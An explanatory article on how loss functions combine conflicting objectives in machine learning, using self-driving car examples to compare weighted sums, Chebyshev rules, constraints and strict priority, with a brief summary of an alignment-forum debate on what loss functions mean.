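# Loss functions and conflicting objectives in machine learning

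## What a loss function is and why machine learning needs one

A loss function assigns a number to a system's output, with lower numbers being better. Machine learning builds software by adjusting it against data instead of writing out its behaviour as instructions, usually by making a loss as small as possible. Spam filters, translation programs, chatbots and self-driving car software are all built with some version of this process.

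Many machine learning tasks have several goals, or *objectives*, that conflict. A self-driving car should avoid collisions, arrive in reasonable time, ride comfortably and obey traffic law, but sometimes it cannot do all four. Because training works on a single number, designers have to combine the objectives into one. In doing so they settle trade-offs, sometimes without noticing, such as how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth.

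### How training works

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, a model that predicts trip times might take the distance, time of day and weather as inputs and return a number of minutes. The *Introduction* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares parameters to knobs that change what the program does when turned. Training uses data to find good settings for them. Large neural networks work the same way but have millions or billions of parameters.

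Training starts from examples. Each pairs an input $x_i$ (the features of one past trip) with the right answer $y_i$ (how long the trip took). The model, with parameters $w$, produces a prediction $h(x_i; w)$, and the loss function $\ell$ compares this prediction with the right answer and returns a number. Averaging over all $n$ examples gives the *empirical risk*, which Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, set as the quantity to minimise:

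$$R_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

Trying every setting of the knobs is out of the question, so training moves in small steps. The gradient, $\nabla R_n(w)$, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the average loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

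$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla R_n(w)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. For neural networks, a procedure known as backpropagation computes all the slopes efficiently by the chain rule of calculus. In practice each step usually relies on a random handful of examples, which makes the slopes rougher but the steps far cheaper.

Suppose a trip took 10, 10 and 40 minutes on three days, and a model with one parameter, $w$, predicts $w$ minutes every time. If the loss is the squared error $(w - y)^2$, where $y$ is the actual time, the slope of the average loss is $2(w - 20)$. Starting from $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, the slope is −40, so the prediction moves to 4. The slope there is −32, so the prediction moves to 7.2. The next step takes it to 9.76, and it continues towards 20, where the slope is zero and the prediction would stop changing.

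Gradient descent needs a single number to minimize. Two losses have two gradients, and a step that lowers one loss may raise the other, in which case the procedure has no way to determine whether the step was an improvement. Some methods keep several losses separate for longer and look for steps that lower all of them together. Eventually no such steps are left, and choosing among steps that lower some losses but raise others still requires a rule.

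A low empirical risk does not guarantee a useful model. Bottou and colleagues give the example of a function that memorises every training example and answers arbitrarily on everything else. Its empirical risk is zero, but it has learned nothing that helps with new cases. Practitioners therefore split their data into three parts: a training set for reducing the loss, a validation set for choosing among the trained models, and a test set for estimating the chosen model's performance on new cases.

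### Why choosing a loss is a choice of values

According to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, students are free to invent whatever loss they think useful for the task. Their choice can change the prediction even where the task looks purely technical. Suppose the trip-time example used the absolute error $|w - y|$ instead of the squared error. Between 10 and 40, raising the prediction by one minute would add a minute of error on two days and remove a minute on one, so lowering the prediction would reduce the total error until the prediction reached 10.

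| Prediction | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (the median) | 300 | 10 |
| 20 minutes (the mean) | 200 | 13.3 |

For any set of numbers, the mean minimizes average squared error and the median minimizes average absolute error. Both rows use the same data but weigh errors differently. Under squared error, one miss of 30 minutes counts as much as nine misses of 10 minutes, while under absolute error it counts as much as three. Neither prediction would suit a traveller with a train to catch. If each minute of arriving late is more than twice as bad for her as a minute of waiting on the platform, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 40.

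The same effect can reverse a ranking of forecasters. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters: a statistician who knew how the prices were generated and predicted their true mean, an optimist who always predicted 5, and a pessimist who always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. The optimist had the lowest relative error, which is the miss divided by the forecast. The prices were usually low and occasionally very high, so their mean and median were far apart. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the scoring rule in advance or asking them explicitly for a mean or a median. A forecaster who knew both the prices'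 behaviour and the rule matched or beat all three on every score.

In a decision about braking, the values are easier to see. Suppose a car's sensors report something ahead, and the car's software estimates a probability $p$ that it is a real obstacle. Let $c_m$ be the cost of a missed obstacle and $c_f$ the cost of a needless stop. Driving on has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$, and braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_f$. Braking is the cheaper choice whenever

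$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If the loss for a missed obstacle is 1,000 times the loss for a needless stop, the car minimizes its expected loss by braking whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Braking for a shadow that has a 0.2% chance of being a person is then correct, even though, if the car's estimates are accurate, it will stop needlessly 499 times in such situations for every time it stops for someone. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the threshold rises to about 9%, so the ride is much smoother but the car hits more people.

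Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be optimal to act as if one thing is true even when another is more probable, as when a bank holds up a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Standard classifiers aim for accuracy and so use a threshold of 50%, which assumes that both kinds of mistake have the same cost. Elkan recommends training the model to estimate probabilities from the data as they stand, then applying the costs in an explicit decision rule. This keeps the ratio of costs visible, so people can debate it and change it without retraining the model.

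The costs can also vary between situations. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same formula and notes that each case can have its own threshold. A needless stop at walking pace with an empty road behind does almost no harm, but one on a motorway with a lorry close behind may cause a crash. In that case $c_f$ includes a safety cost, and the decision is a trade-off between two dangers.

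### The goal, the training loss and the metric

People easily confuse three things when they talk about what a system "optimises". The *goal* is what people want from the system. The *training loss* is the number that gradient descent reduces. The *metric* is the number people use to judge the result.

The goal, the metric and the training loss differ even in a simple task. Bottou and colleagues describe a program that sorts documents into those about politics and those about other things. The goal is useful sorting, and a natural metric is the share of documents the program gets wrong. This share makes a poor training loss because it changes in jumps. A slight change to one parameter usually changes no document's label, so the slope is zero and gives gradient descent no direction. Practitioners instead train on a smooth substitute such as the log-loss, $\log(1 + e^{-hy})$, where $y$ is 1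 or −1 and $h$ is the program's score. For a political document ($y = 1$), a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.64 and a score of 2 gives 0.13. Both scores produce the correct label, so the metric is the same for both, but the log-loss falls as the score rises, which gives gradient descent a direction.

The log-loss is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what people want. The error rate is also a proxy, but one step closer to what they want. A poor match between one step and the next can spoil the result even when training works correctly. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) describes such a mismatch in forecasting. An evaluator who uses the absolute error to score a forecaster's mean penalises her for answering a different question, since she would have reported the median if she had known how she would be scored.

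Training a car to imitate human drivers follows the same pattern. The examples are recorded situations, the right answer is what the human driver did next, and the loss measures how far the model's proposed action is from that answer. The goal is good driving, but the recordings contain ordinary driving. If most drivers in the data slightly exceed the speed limit, the model with the lowest loss will too. A metric such as collisions per million simulated miles may reveal problems that the imitation loss does not capture.

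Language models learn in a closely related way, by predicting the next word (more exactly, word fragment) in a large body of text. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents work from the robotaxi company Waymo that combines the two cases by treating vehicle paths as sentences in a language whose words are small movements. The loss doesn't refer to the goal in either case. A model may predict text very well and still give false or unhelpful answers, so truth and helpfulness have to be measured with other metrics.

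Reinforcement learning suits tasks in which nobody can supply the right answer for each step. The system acts, and a *reward function* gives a number to what happens, higher being better, so that a reward is a loss with the sign reversed. The rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation is its *policy*, written $\pi$, and the rewards of one run add up to its *return*. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return:

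$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\right]$$

The training program cannot compute slopes through the reactions of other road users, so it tries out actions and makes those that led to higher returns more likely. It still aims to improve a single number. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this kind of training in simulation, where the driving software receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

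Waymo's system also shows how a training signal and a metric can overlap. A component called the Critic both examines driving logs for poor behaviour and takes part in the reinforcement learning. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents the Critic as a safeguard against the driver "grading its own homework". It may well be one, but the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model, so an error in that model could affect both the driving and its assessment. A metric that feeds back into training is also a weaker check than one that stays outside it.

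### Where "machine learning is optimisation" needs qualifying

Training a machine learning model is optimisation, but a deployed product involves more than training. Engineers often surround a trained model with fixed limits that no amount of reward can outweigh. Waymo says a separate validation layer in its cars checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. The layer is itself partly trained, so the system does not divide neatly into a learned model and written rules. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued that competitors take on risk by relying increasingly on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands. Waymo has a commercial interest in that comparison, and its posts describe the design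 but give no measurements of what the validation layer contributes.

People also choose among trained models, and they seldom do so by the training loss alone. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) sets out twelve criteria for releasing a new version of the software, and argues that no single metric or method can evaluate safety. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) observe more generally, from their work with public institutions, that the algorithm optimises one number, while the organisation trains several models, compares them on several metrics and picks one according to its priorities. They regard the choice of objective as a political decision that belongs to the people with a stake in the outcome. In their view, the data scientist's role is to lay out the options and their consequences. Choosing among models in this way can correct for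 a crude training loss, but the choice is limited to the models that training produced.

Gradient descent selects parameters that give a low loss on the training data, but the resulting system does not necessarily represent the loss or try to reduce it. TurnTrout, a pseudonymous writer on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, separates several meanings of the phrase "loss function": a calculation that physically changes the system during training, the mathematical function behind that calculation, a supposed representation of a human goal such as writing good novels, and something that the system itself might want to minimise. He thinks that treating a loss function as a representation of a human goal invites confusion, and that it is clearer to say how the system should think and act and why a given loss would produce this.

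In reply to TurnTrout's argument, a commenter setting out the position of the research group ARC (the Alignment Research Center) defends part of the usual way of talking. The commenter argues that if bad behaviour receives a high loss, training tends to correct it, and that low loss across many training situations is some reason to expect low loss in others. In the commenter's view, training could plausibly find a system that reasons explicitly about how to achieve a low loss, or one that pursues no goals at all. The disagreement is about how to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and knowing the loss function is not enough to settle it.

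### Conflict between objectives

Waymo's Critic checks for faults in safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress and braking comfort. These objectives conflict whenever no available action is best on all four. Suppose a parked van blocks a car's lane and the centre line is solid, so overtaking is illegal. The scores below are invented, and lower is better in every column.

| Action | Risk | Delay (seconds) | Discomfort | Law broken |
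|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line slowly | 3 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross the line fast | 5 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Brake late, then wait | 2 | 90 | 3 | 0 |

Braking late is a mistake, since waiting does at least as well in every column and better in two. The other three actions are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no alternative does better than they do on one objective without doing worse on another. With $L_i(a)$ for the loss of action $a$ on objective $i$, an action $a$ is Pareto-optimal if no other action $b$ has $L_i(b) \le L_i(a)$ for every objective and $L_i(b) < L_i(a)$ for at least one. Keeping only the Pareto-optimal actions rules out mistakes like braking late, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between objectives when choosing among the actions that remain.

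Whether objectives conflict, and how badly, depends on the options available. A car that noticed the van early enough to take a parallel street might lose only a few seconds and break no law. De Unánue and Sobrino cite studies of public-policy systems in which the trade-off between accuracy and fairness was often negligible, and they attribute this to searching over many designs instead of adjusting a single model. A conflict in the table may therefore arise because the table leaves out better options.

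When a conflict remains, the usual way to get one number is a *weighted sum*, or linear scalarisation, which multiplies each objective by a fixed number and adds up the results:

$$L(a) = w_1 L_1(a) + w_2 L_2(a) + \dots + w_k L_k(a)$$

Published reward functions for driving commonly take this form. With weights of 10 for risk, 1 for delay, 5 for discomfort and 20 for breaking the law, the loss is 100 for waiting, 70 for crossing slowly, 100 for crossing fast and 125 for braking late, so the car crosses the line slowly. If the designer raises the weight on breaking the law to 60, the loss for crossing slowly rises to 110 and the car waits. The weights work as exchange rates, so in the first version one traffic violation is worth 20 seconds of delay, whether or not anyone on the design team would have agreed to that.

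If all the weights are positive, the action with the lowest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because any action that did better on one objective and no worse on the others would have a lower sum. In some problems, though, a Pareto-optimal action does not have the lowest sum under any choice of weights.

Weighted sums also appear in problems that people don't usually think of as involving values. For the politics classifier, Bottou and colleagues minimise the average log-loss plus a penalty on large parameters, weighted by $\lambda$. They include the penalty because smaller parameters tend to work better on new documents. To set $\lambda$, practitioners train with several values and keep the one that performs best on the validation set. This works because both terms serve the same aim, accuracy on unseen documents, which the validation set measures. A validation set can be used to choose the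 weights on risk, delay, comfort and law only after someone has decided what the best overall drive would be.

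## Theory: what a weighted sum of objectives can select

An invented example of a car crossing a busy junction shows why some Pareto-optimal options don't win under any weights. In option A, the car waits until the road is clear in both directions. In option B, it edges forward and takes a moderate gap in the traffic. In option C, it goes at the first gap. Each option has a score for risk (say, collisions per million crossings) and a score for delay in minutes, and lower is better for both. The (risk, delay) scores are A (1, 9), B (6, 6) and C (9, 1). All three options are Pareto-optimal because switching from any of them to another improves one score and worsens the other.

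### Straight lines and dents

Let $w$ be the weight on risk and $1-w$ the weight on delay. The weighted sums are then

$$A:\; 9 - 8w \qquad B:\; 6 \qquad C:\; 1 + 8w$$

B beats A only if $w$ is below 3/8, and it beats C only if $w$ is above 5/8. No weight meets both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects B.

| Option | Risk | Delay | Sum, $w = 0.3$ | Sum, $w = 0.5$ | Sum, $w = 0.7$ | Worse score |
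|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.6 | 9 |

On a graph of risk against delay, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Reducing the sum slides the line towards the origin, and the last option it touches wins. The line through A and C contains the points whose risk and delay add up to 10. B's scores add up to 12, so it lies on the far side of that line from the origin, in a dent in the trade-off curve. Whatever its slope, the sliding line passes B before it reaches the last of the other two, so no weights select B. If B's scores were (4, 4), it would lie on the origin's side of the line through A and C and win for any $w$ between 3/8 and 5/8.

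The same holds for any number of options and objectives. Súkeník and Lampert (2022) explain in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* that weighted sums can find only the Pareto-optimal solutions on the convex hull of the trade-off curve, which is roughly the shape of a string pulled tight across the curve's dents.

Dents also occur in trained networks, even very simple ones. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied linear networks that make several predictions from one shared hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest possible loss at the same time. In a narrower layer, the tasks compete for capacity. For a single-unit layer, Hu and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off only if one can flip the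 signs of some tasks' ideal predictions so that no two are negatively correlated.

Three tasks are enough to break this condition, for example when the first correlates positively with the second and the second with the third, but the first correlates negatively with the third. Flipping the sign of one task reverses two of the three correlations, so the number of negative correlations stays odd. In a simple random model, the probability that the condition holds shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks. The solutions that weighted sums miss tend to be balanced ones, with moderate performance on every task.

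These proofs cover only linear networks whose hidden layer has either one unit or one unit fewer than the number of tasks. They do not establish how much weighted sums lose in the large networks that people use, and only experiments can settle that. In convex problems, which have no dents, weighted sums lose nothing. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) points out that no algorithm can beat well-chosen weights there.

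### Minimising the worse score

B does win under a different rule. The Chebyshev rule multiplies each objective by a weight, as before, but then minimises the largest of the results instead of their sum:

$$L(a) = \max\big(w_1 L_1(a),\; w_2 L_2(a),\; \dots,\; w_k L_k(a)\big)$$

With equal weights, each option is judged by its worse score, which is 9 for A, 6 for B and 9 for C. B wins whenever the weight on risk is between 0.4 and 0.6. On the graph, points with equal Chebyshev scores form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach into a dent. A designer using Chebyshev scores can select any Pareto-optimal option by varying the weights.

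*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rule guarantees a Pareto-optimal policy when the winner is unique. When several options tie, some of them may be worse than others on one objective and better on none. For example, a fourth option that scored (6, 4) would be better than B, but the two would tie because the worse of each option's two scores is 6.

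The rule also ignores everything except the worst term. Suppose the fourth option scored (6.1, 1) instead. It would save five minutes and increase risk very slightly, but the Chebyshev rule with equal weights would still choose B. A designer who wants large gains on one objective to make up for small losses on another has a reason to prefer a sum. Minimising the worst case makes more sense when the designer doesn't know which term will matter. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that minimising the worst case is the same mathematical problem as planning for the worst of several possible models of the world.

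### Choosing at random

A good objection to the example of B is that randomizing between A and C does better on average. Suppose the car tosses a fair coin at each junction and chooses A on heads and C on tails. Its average risk is $(1 + 9)/2 = 5$ and its average delay is $(9 + 1)/2 = 5$. Both are lower than B's, so a designer who cares only about averages has no reason to want B.

The reply holds generally. If a policy follows $\pi_1$ with probability $t$ and $\pi_2$ the rest of the time, its average loss on every objective $i$ is

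$$t\,L_i(\pi_1) + (1-t)\,L_i(\pi_2)$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, this traces the straight line between the two outcomes. The set of reachable averages therefore contains the line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. A convex set has no dents, so at every Pareto-optimal point some straight line touches the set without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Qiu and colleagues prove that positive weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may randomise, but that this can fail when a policy must always act the same way in the same situation. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that for any policy in a dent, some mixture of other policies does better. Hu and colleagues also propose randomising for networks that make predictions, by using one of two trained networks at random for each input.

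Every mixture of A and C has a risk and a delay that add up to 10, so with equal weights they all tie. With any other weights, the minimum is always choosing A or always choosing C. The fair coin therefore minimises the equally weighted sum, but no choice of weights selects it over the other mixtures. Zheng (2024), in *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, proves a similar result for a test problem whose $k+1$ Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on a straight line. If the optimiser returns one solution for each set of weights, it finds at most three of the outcomes, however many sets of weights it tries. For mixtures of A and C, the Chebyshev rule selects the fair coin with equal weights and other mixtures with other weights.

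The average also differs from what happens on each trip. No single crossing has the outcome (5, 5), and half the crossings have a risk of 9, which is higher than the risk of B. For the coin toss, the worse of the two average scores is 5, but the average of each crossing's worse score is 9. B scores 6 either way. An insurer covering a million crossings may care only about the first measure, while a pedestrian in front of a car that has just drawn option C has reason to care about the second. The theorem on convex sets is about averages, so it doesn't help to decide between these two measures.

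Applying the Chebyshev rule to each trip requires the car to keep track of what it has already lost when it chooses its next action. A weighted sum does not require this, because the score of a trip is the sum of the scores of its steps. The worse of two totals cannot be split into scores for each step. Suppose a trip has two junctions like the one above. A car that took A at the first has a score of (1, 9) so far, and the best it can do is to take C at the second, for a total of (10, 10). A car that took C at the first should take A at the second. The best action at the second junction therefore depends on the car's history, as the *Survey* notes for rules of this kind in general.

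### Why weights are hard to set

Even when suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) describes the choice as potentially very hard even for an experienced practitioner who knows the problem well. This is partly because the weights depend on details unrelated to anyone's priorities.

A change of units is the simplest case. With a weight of 2 on risk and 1 on delay in minutes, A scores 11 and C scores 19, so the car waits for a clear road. If an engineer changes the software to record delay in seconds but keeps the same weights, A scores 542 and C scores 78, so the car goes at the first gap. Each minute of delay now counts 60 times as much. The engineer has to divide the weight on delay by 60 to restore the old behaviour.

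A common remedy is to divide each term by its range, so that every term has a range of 1. The effect of each weight then depends on which options are being compared. At the junction, delay runs from 1 to 9 minutes, a range of 8. Adding an option with a delay of 81 minutes and a moderate risk increases the range to 80, so each minute counts a tenth as much. With a weight of 1 on risk and 2 on delay, this switches the choice from C to A, even though the new option is never chosen.

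Adding a constant to one objective can change which option some rules select, but it doesn't affect a weighted sum's choice. Suppose delay included 20 minutes of unavoidable driving, which would make the scores A (1, 29), B (6, 26) and C (9, 21). A weighted sum would select the same option as before, because every sum would rise by the same amount. The Chebyshev rule with equal weights would switch from B to C, because delay would be the worse score for every option and risk would no longer count. Wegel, So and colleagues (2025), in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, warn of this problem in machine learning, where some tasks have a much higher unavoidable loss than others. They recommend subtracting the lowest achievable loss from each objective before combining them. Designers can do this only if they know or can estimate that loss.

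Weights also give poor control over the result. At the junction, reducing the weight on risk from 0.99 to 0.51 changes nothing, but reducing it further to 0.49 switches the car's choice from A to C and multiplies its risk by nine. The same weights can produce a cautious car at one junction and a reckless one at another, because they set only the exchange rate between risk and delay, while the amount of each depends on the available options. A designer may have a much clearer idea of how much risk is acceptable than of how many minutes of delay a unit of risk is worth.

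### Setting a limit and letting the optimiser find the weight

In the constraint method, the designer minimises one objective and sets limits on the others, for example seeking the shortest delay with a risk of at most 6. At the junction, A and B both meet this limit and B is quicker, so the method selects B. The method can therefore select options in dents, and the designer can obtain any Pareto-optimal option by choosing the right limits.

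Gradient descent still needs a single number. Write $R(a)$ for the risk of option $a$, $D(a)$ for its delay and $\varepsilon$ for the limit on risk. The standard approach adds the limit to the loss with an adjustable price $\lambda \ge 0$, the *Lagrange multiplier*:

$$D(a) + \lambda\,\big(R(a) - \varepsilon\big)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $-\lambda\varepsilon$ is the same for every option, so what remains is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on delay and $\lambda$ on risk. The difference is that the optimiser adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes:

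$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(R(a) - \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the risk is above the limit, the price of risk rises and the next option is safer. If the risk is below the limit, the price falls. Where the process settles, either the risk is exactly at the limit or the price is zero, which means that the limit makes no difference.

Suppose the car could drive at any level of risk $R$, with a delay of $36/R$ minutes. If risk is limited to 4, the delay is 9 minutes. The slope of the delay curve there is $-36/4^2 = -2.25$, so extra risk would reduce delay at a rate of 2.25 minutes per unit. The multiplier has to cancel this slope, so it is 2.25, and $36/R + 2.25R$ has its minimum at $R = 4$. A limit of 3 gives a delay of 12 minutes and a multiplier of 4. The multiplier is therefore the exchange rate between delay and risk that the limit implies.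 A designer who thinks 4 minutes is too much delay to accept for one unit less risk can relax the limit.

In this example, a weight of 2.25 would have given the designer the same car as the limit. In general, some weight gives the same result as the limit when the set of reachable outcomes has no dents and at least one option is strictly below the limit. Setting a limit then makes no new outcomes reachable, but a limit is easier for the designer to judge than a weight. The right weight also changes with the situation, and the optimiser can recalculate it while the limit stays the same.

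At the junction, the right choice under a risk limit of 6 is B, but B minimises no weighted sum, so no value of $\lambda$ leads to it. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the car chooses C, whose risk of 9 is too high, so $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the car chooses A, whose risk of 1 is lower than it needs to be, so $\lambda$ falls. The car therefore switches back and forth between A and C. If it takes A on three-eighths of crossings and C on the rest, the average risk is exactly 6 and the average delay is 4 minutes, two less than B's. The car then meets the limit on average but breaks it on five crossings out of eight, so whoever writes the limit has to specify whether it applies to the average or to every crossing.

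Many systems penalize breaking a limit with a fixed coefficient instead of an adjustable multiplier, and that coefficient must be chosen carefully. Zheng gives an exact threshold for the coefficient in a problem where all scores are whole numbers and higher is better. A requirement of at least 6 and a requirement of at least 5.01 allow the same solutions. A solution that scores 5 falls short of the first requirement by 1, so a coefficient just above 1 is enough to keep it from being selected. It falls short of the second by only 0.01, so the coefficient has to exceed 100.

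### Strict priority and large weights

Some designers reject exchange rates altogether and put safety first. Under strict priority, the car chooses the option with the lowest risk and considers delay only when options tie on risk. At the junction it chooses A. This amounts to an infinite price on risk, which standard expected-utility theory rules out, but a large finite price can lead to the same choices. With a weight of 1 on delay and $W$ on risk, A beats both B and C whenever $W$ is above 1. For any finite list of options, a weight is large enough if

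$$W > \frac{\text{largest difference in delay}}{\text{smallest non-zero difference in risk}}$$

because even the smallest gain in safety then outweighs the greatest possible saving of time.

A car that can vary its speed and steering continuously has infinitely many options, and the differences in risk between them can be arbitrarily small. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) worked out when finite weights still reproduce strict priority. Their research prototype at the self-driving company Torc Robotics, tested only in simulation, ranks traffic rules in three tiers: safety, law and comfort. Following the ranking exactly takes four successive optimisations for every decision, one for each tier and one for performance, while a weighted sum takes one. In one comparison, the median decision time was 10.85 seconds with the exact method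 and 1.14 seconds with a weighted sum. Both far exceed the tenth of a second available to the planner.

In convex problems, as at the junction, weights reproduce strict priority if and only if the flat surface they define touches the set of reachable outcomes at the solution strict priority would choose. Whether any finite weights do this depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose a rule limits a car to 3 metres per second, and the car's performance loss is $(v - 10)^2$, where $v$ is its speed. At the limit, the loss falls with speed at a rate of 14, which is also the value of the Lagrange multiplier.

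A penalty proportional to the excess speed, $w \max(0, v - 3)$, has a slope of $w$ above the limit, so any weight of 14 or more holds the car at exactly 3 metres per second. A squared penalty, $w \max(0, v-3)^2$, has a slope of zero at the limit, so the car exceeds the limit at any finite weight. It settles at $3 + 7/(1+w)$ metres per second, which is 3.07 with a weight of 100 and 3.007 with a weight of 1,000. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that, in general, proportional penalties can be exact at a finite weight, but squared penalties cannot be wherever the multiplier is above zero.

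Engineers often separate the tiers by large factors, and the prototype's hand-set weights had a ratio of 100 to 10 to 1. Hajieghrary and colleagues looked for suitable weights at the first recorded moment of 14 kinds of traffic scenario and found them in 11. In nine of the 11, the calculated weights were equal or had a ratio of about 2 to 1 to 1. In three of these nine, the equal weights were the midpoint of the range the method allowed, so they show that equal weights work, not that they are necessary. A separate check found that two kinds of scenario needed a comfort weight of at least about 89, while the hand-set value was 10. The hand-set weights put the tiers in the right order, but the lowest weight was too small to outweigh the performance objective.

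In each of the 14 kinds of scenario, no single set of weights reproduced strict priority at every sampled moment. The researchers also recorded one simulated episode, in which the car followed a slow vehicle, every tenth of a second. They found suitable weights for 83 of the 144 usable moments, but the weights for one moment still worked at the next in only 9 of 82 cases. The set of rules that limited the car's movement changed almost every time, and the multipliers changed with it. This was only one episode, but it fits the sampled results from the other scenarios. For a planner of this kind, fixed weights can only approximate strict priority.

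An exact priority ordering may be a poor goal. Suppose the junction also has an option D, in which the car barely moves. D has a risk of 0.99, 1% lower than A's, and a delay of 1,000 minutes, or more than 16 hours. Strict priority chooses D because it has the lowest risk and delay counts only in a tie. A weighted sum switches from A to D once the weight on risk passes 99,100. A designer who kept raising the weight to make the car safer would see no change for a long time, and then the car would almost stop moving. Treating risks within 0.05 of each other as equal would solve the problem here, but somebody has to choose the 0.05, and that choice trades risk against delay.

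The 1% difference may be an error, because designers estimate risk from limited data. If D's true risk were 1, D would be no safer than A and much slower. Súkeník and Lampert prove that, with enough data, every truly Pareto-optimal model has a close counterpart among the models that are Pareto-optimal on the training data. However, some models that look Pareto-optimal on the training data are not close to any that truly are. An option with a tiny estimated advantage on one objective and a terrible score on another is a plausible example, and strict priority on the first objective would select it.

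These results take the scores as given and show which options a rule can select. They prove that no weights select B, that a limit on risk does, and that a coin toss beats B on average. They cannot show that a car should use B rather than A, because that depends on how much a minute of one person's time is worth compared with a small risk to someone else. Wegel and colleagues describe all Pareto-optimal trade-offs as equally valid in decision theory, and by that standard the almost parked car is as good a choice as the other three.

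## Theory: when goals do not fit one number or cannot all be met

How much delay someone would accept to avoid a small risk depends on their preferences. According to a well-known argument in decision theory, anyone with consistent preferences already has a definite trade-off between the two, and a single number for each outcome can express it. If the argument is right, combining objectives into one number loses nothing that a person with consistent preferences would want to keep.

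### The case for one number

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, for ranking gambles, where a gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates the axioms for systems that learn from rewards. A designer might, for example, have to rank gambles over three outcomes of a car trip: a quick trip, a slow trip and a crash.

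Completeness requires her to rank every pair of gambles, though she may rank two as equal. Transitivity requires that if she prefers one gamble to a second and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third. Independence requires that adding the same chance of some other outcome to both gambles leaves her preference unchanged. If she prefers a quick trip to a slow one, she must also prefer a coin toss between a quick trip and a crash to a coin toss between a slow trip and a crash. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes she ranks from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.

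Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function $u$, called a utility function, gives each outcome a number such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$. She doesn't have to calculate anything, because the numbers follow from her choices. Let the quick trip have a utility of 1 and the crash 0. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain slow trip and a gamble that gives a crash with a probability of one in a million and a quick trip otherwise. The slow trip then has a utility of 0.999999, so a crash costs her a million times as much as the delay. One in a million is her *indifference point*, the risk at which taking the gamble and refusing it are equally good. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are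 arbitrary.

Strict priority for safety breaks the continuity axiom but satisfies the other three. If safety always comes first, any chance of a crash, however small, makes the gamble worse than the slow trip. With no chance of a crash, the gamble is just the quick trip, which is better than the slow one. The designer therefore has no break-even point, where she would be indifferent between the gamble and the slow trip. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to extend the theory to several dimensions, which allows a list of utilities compared in order of priority. Strict priority is therefore coherent, though it can lead to a car that barely moves.

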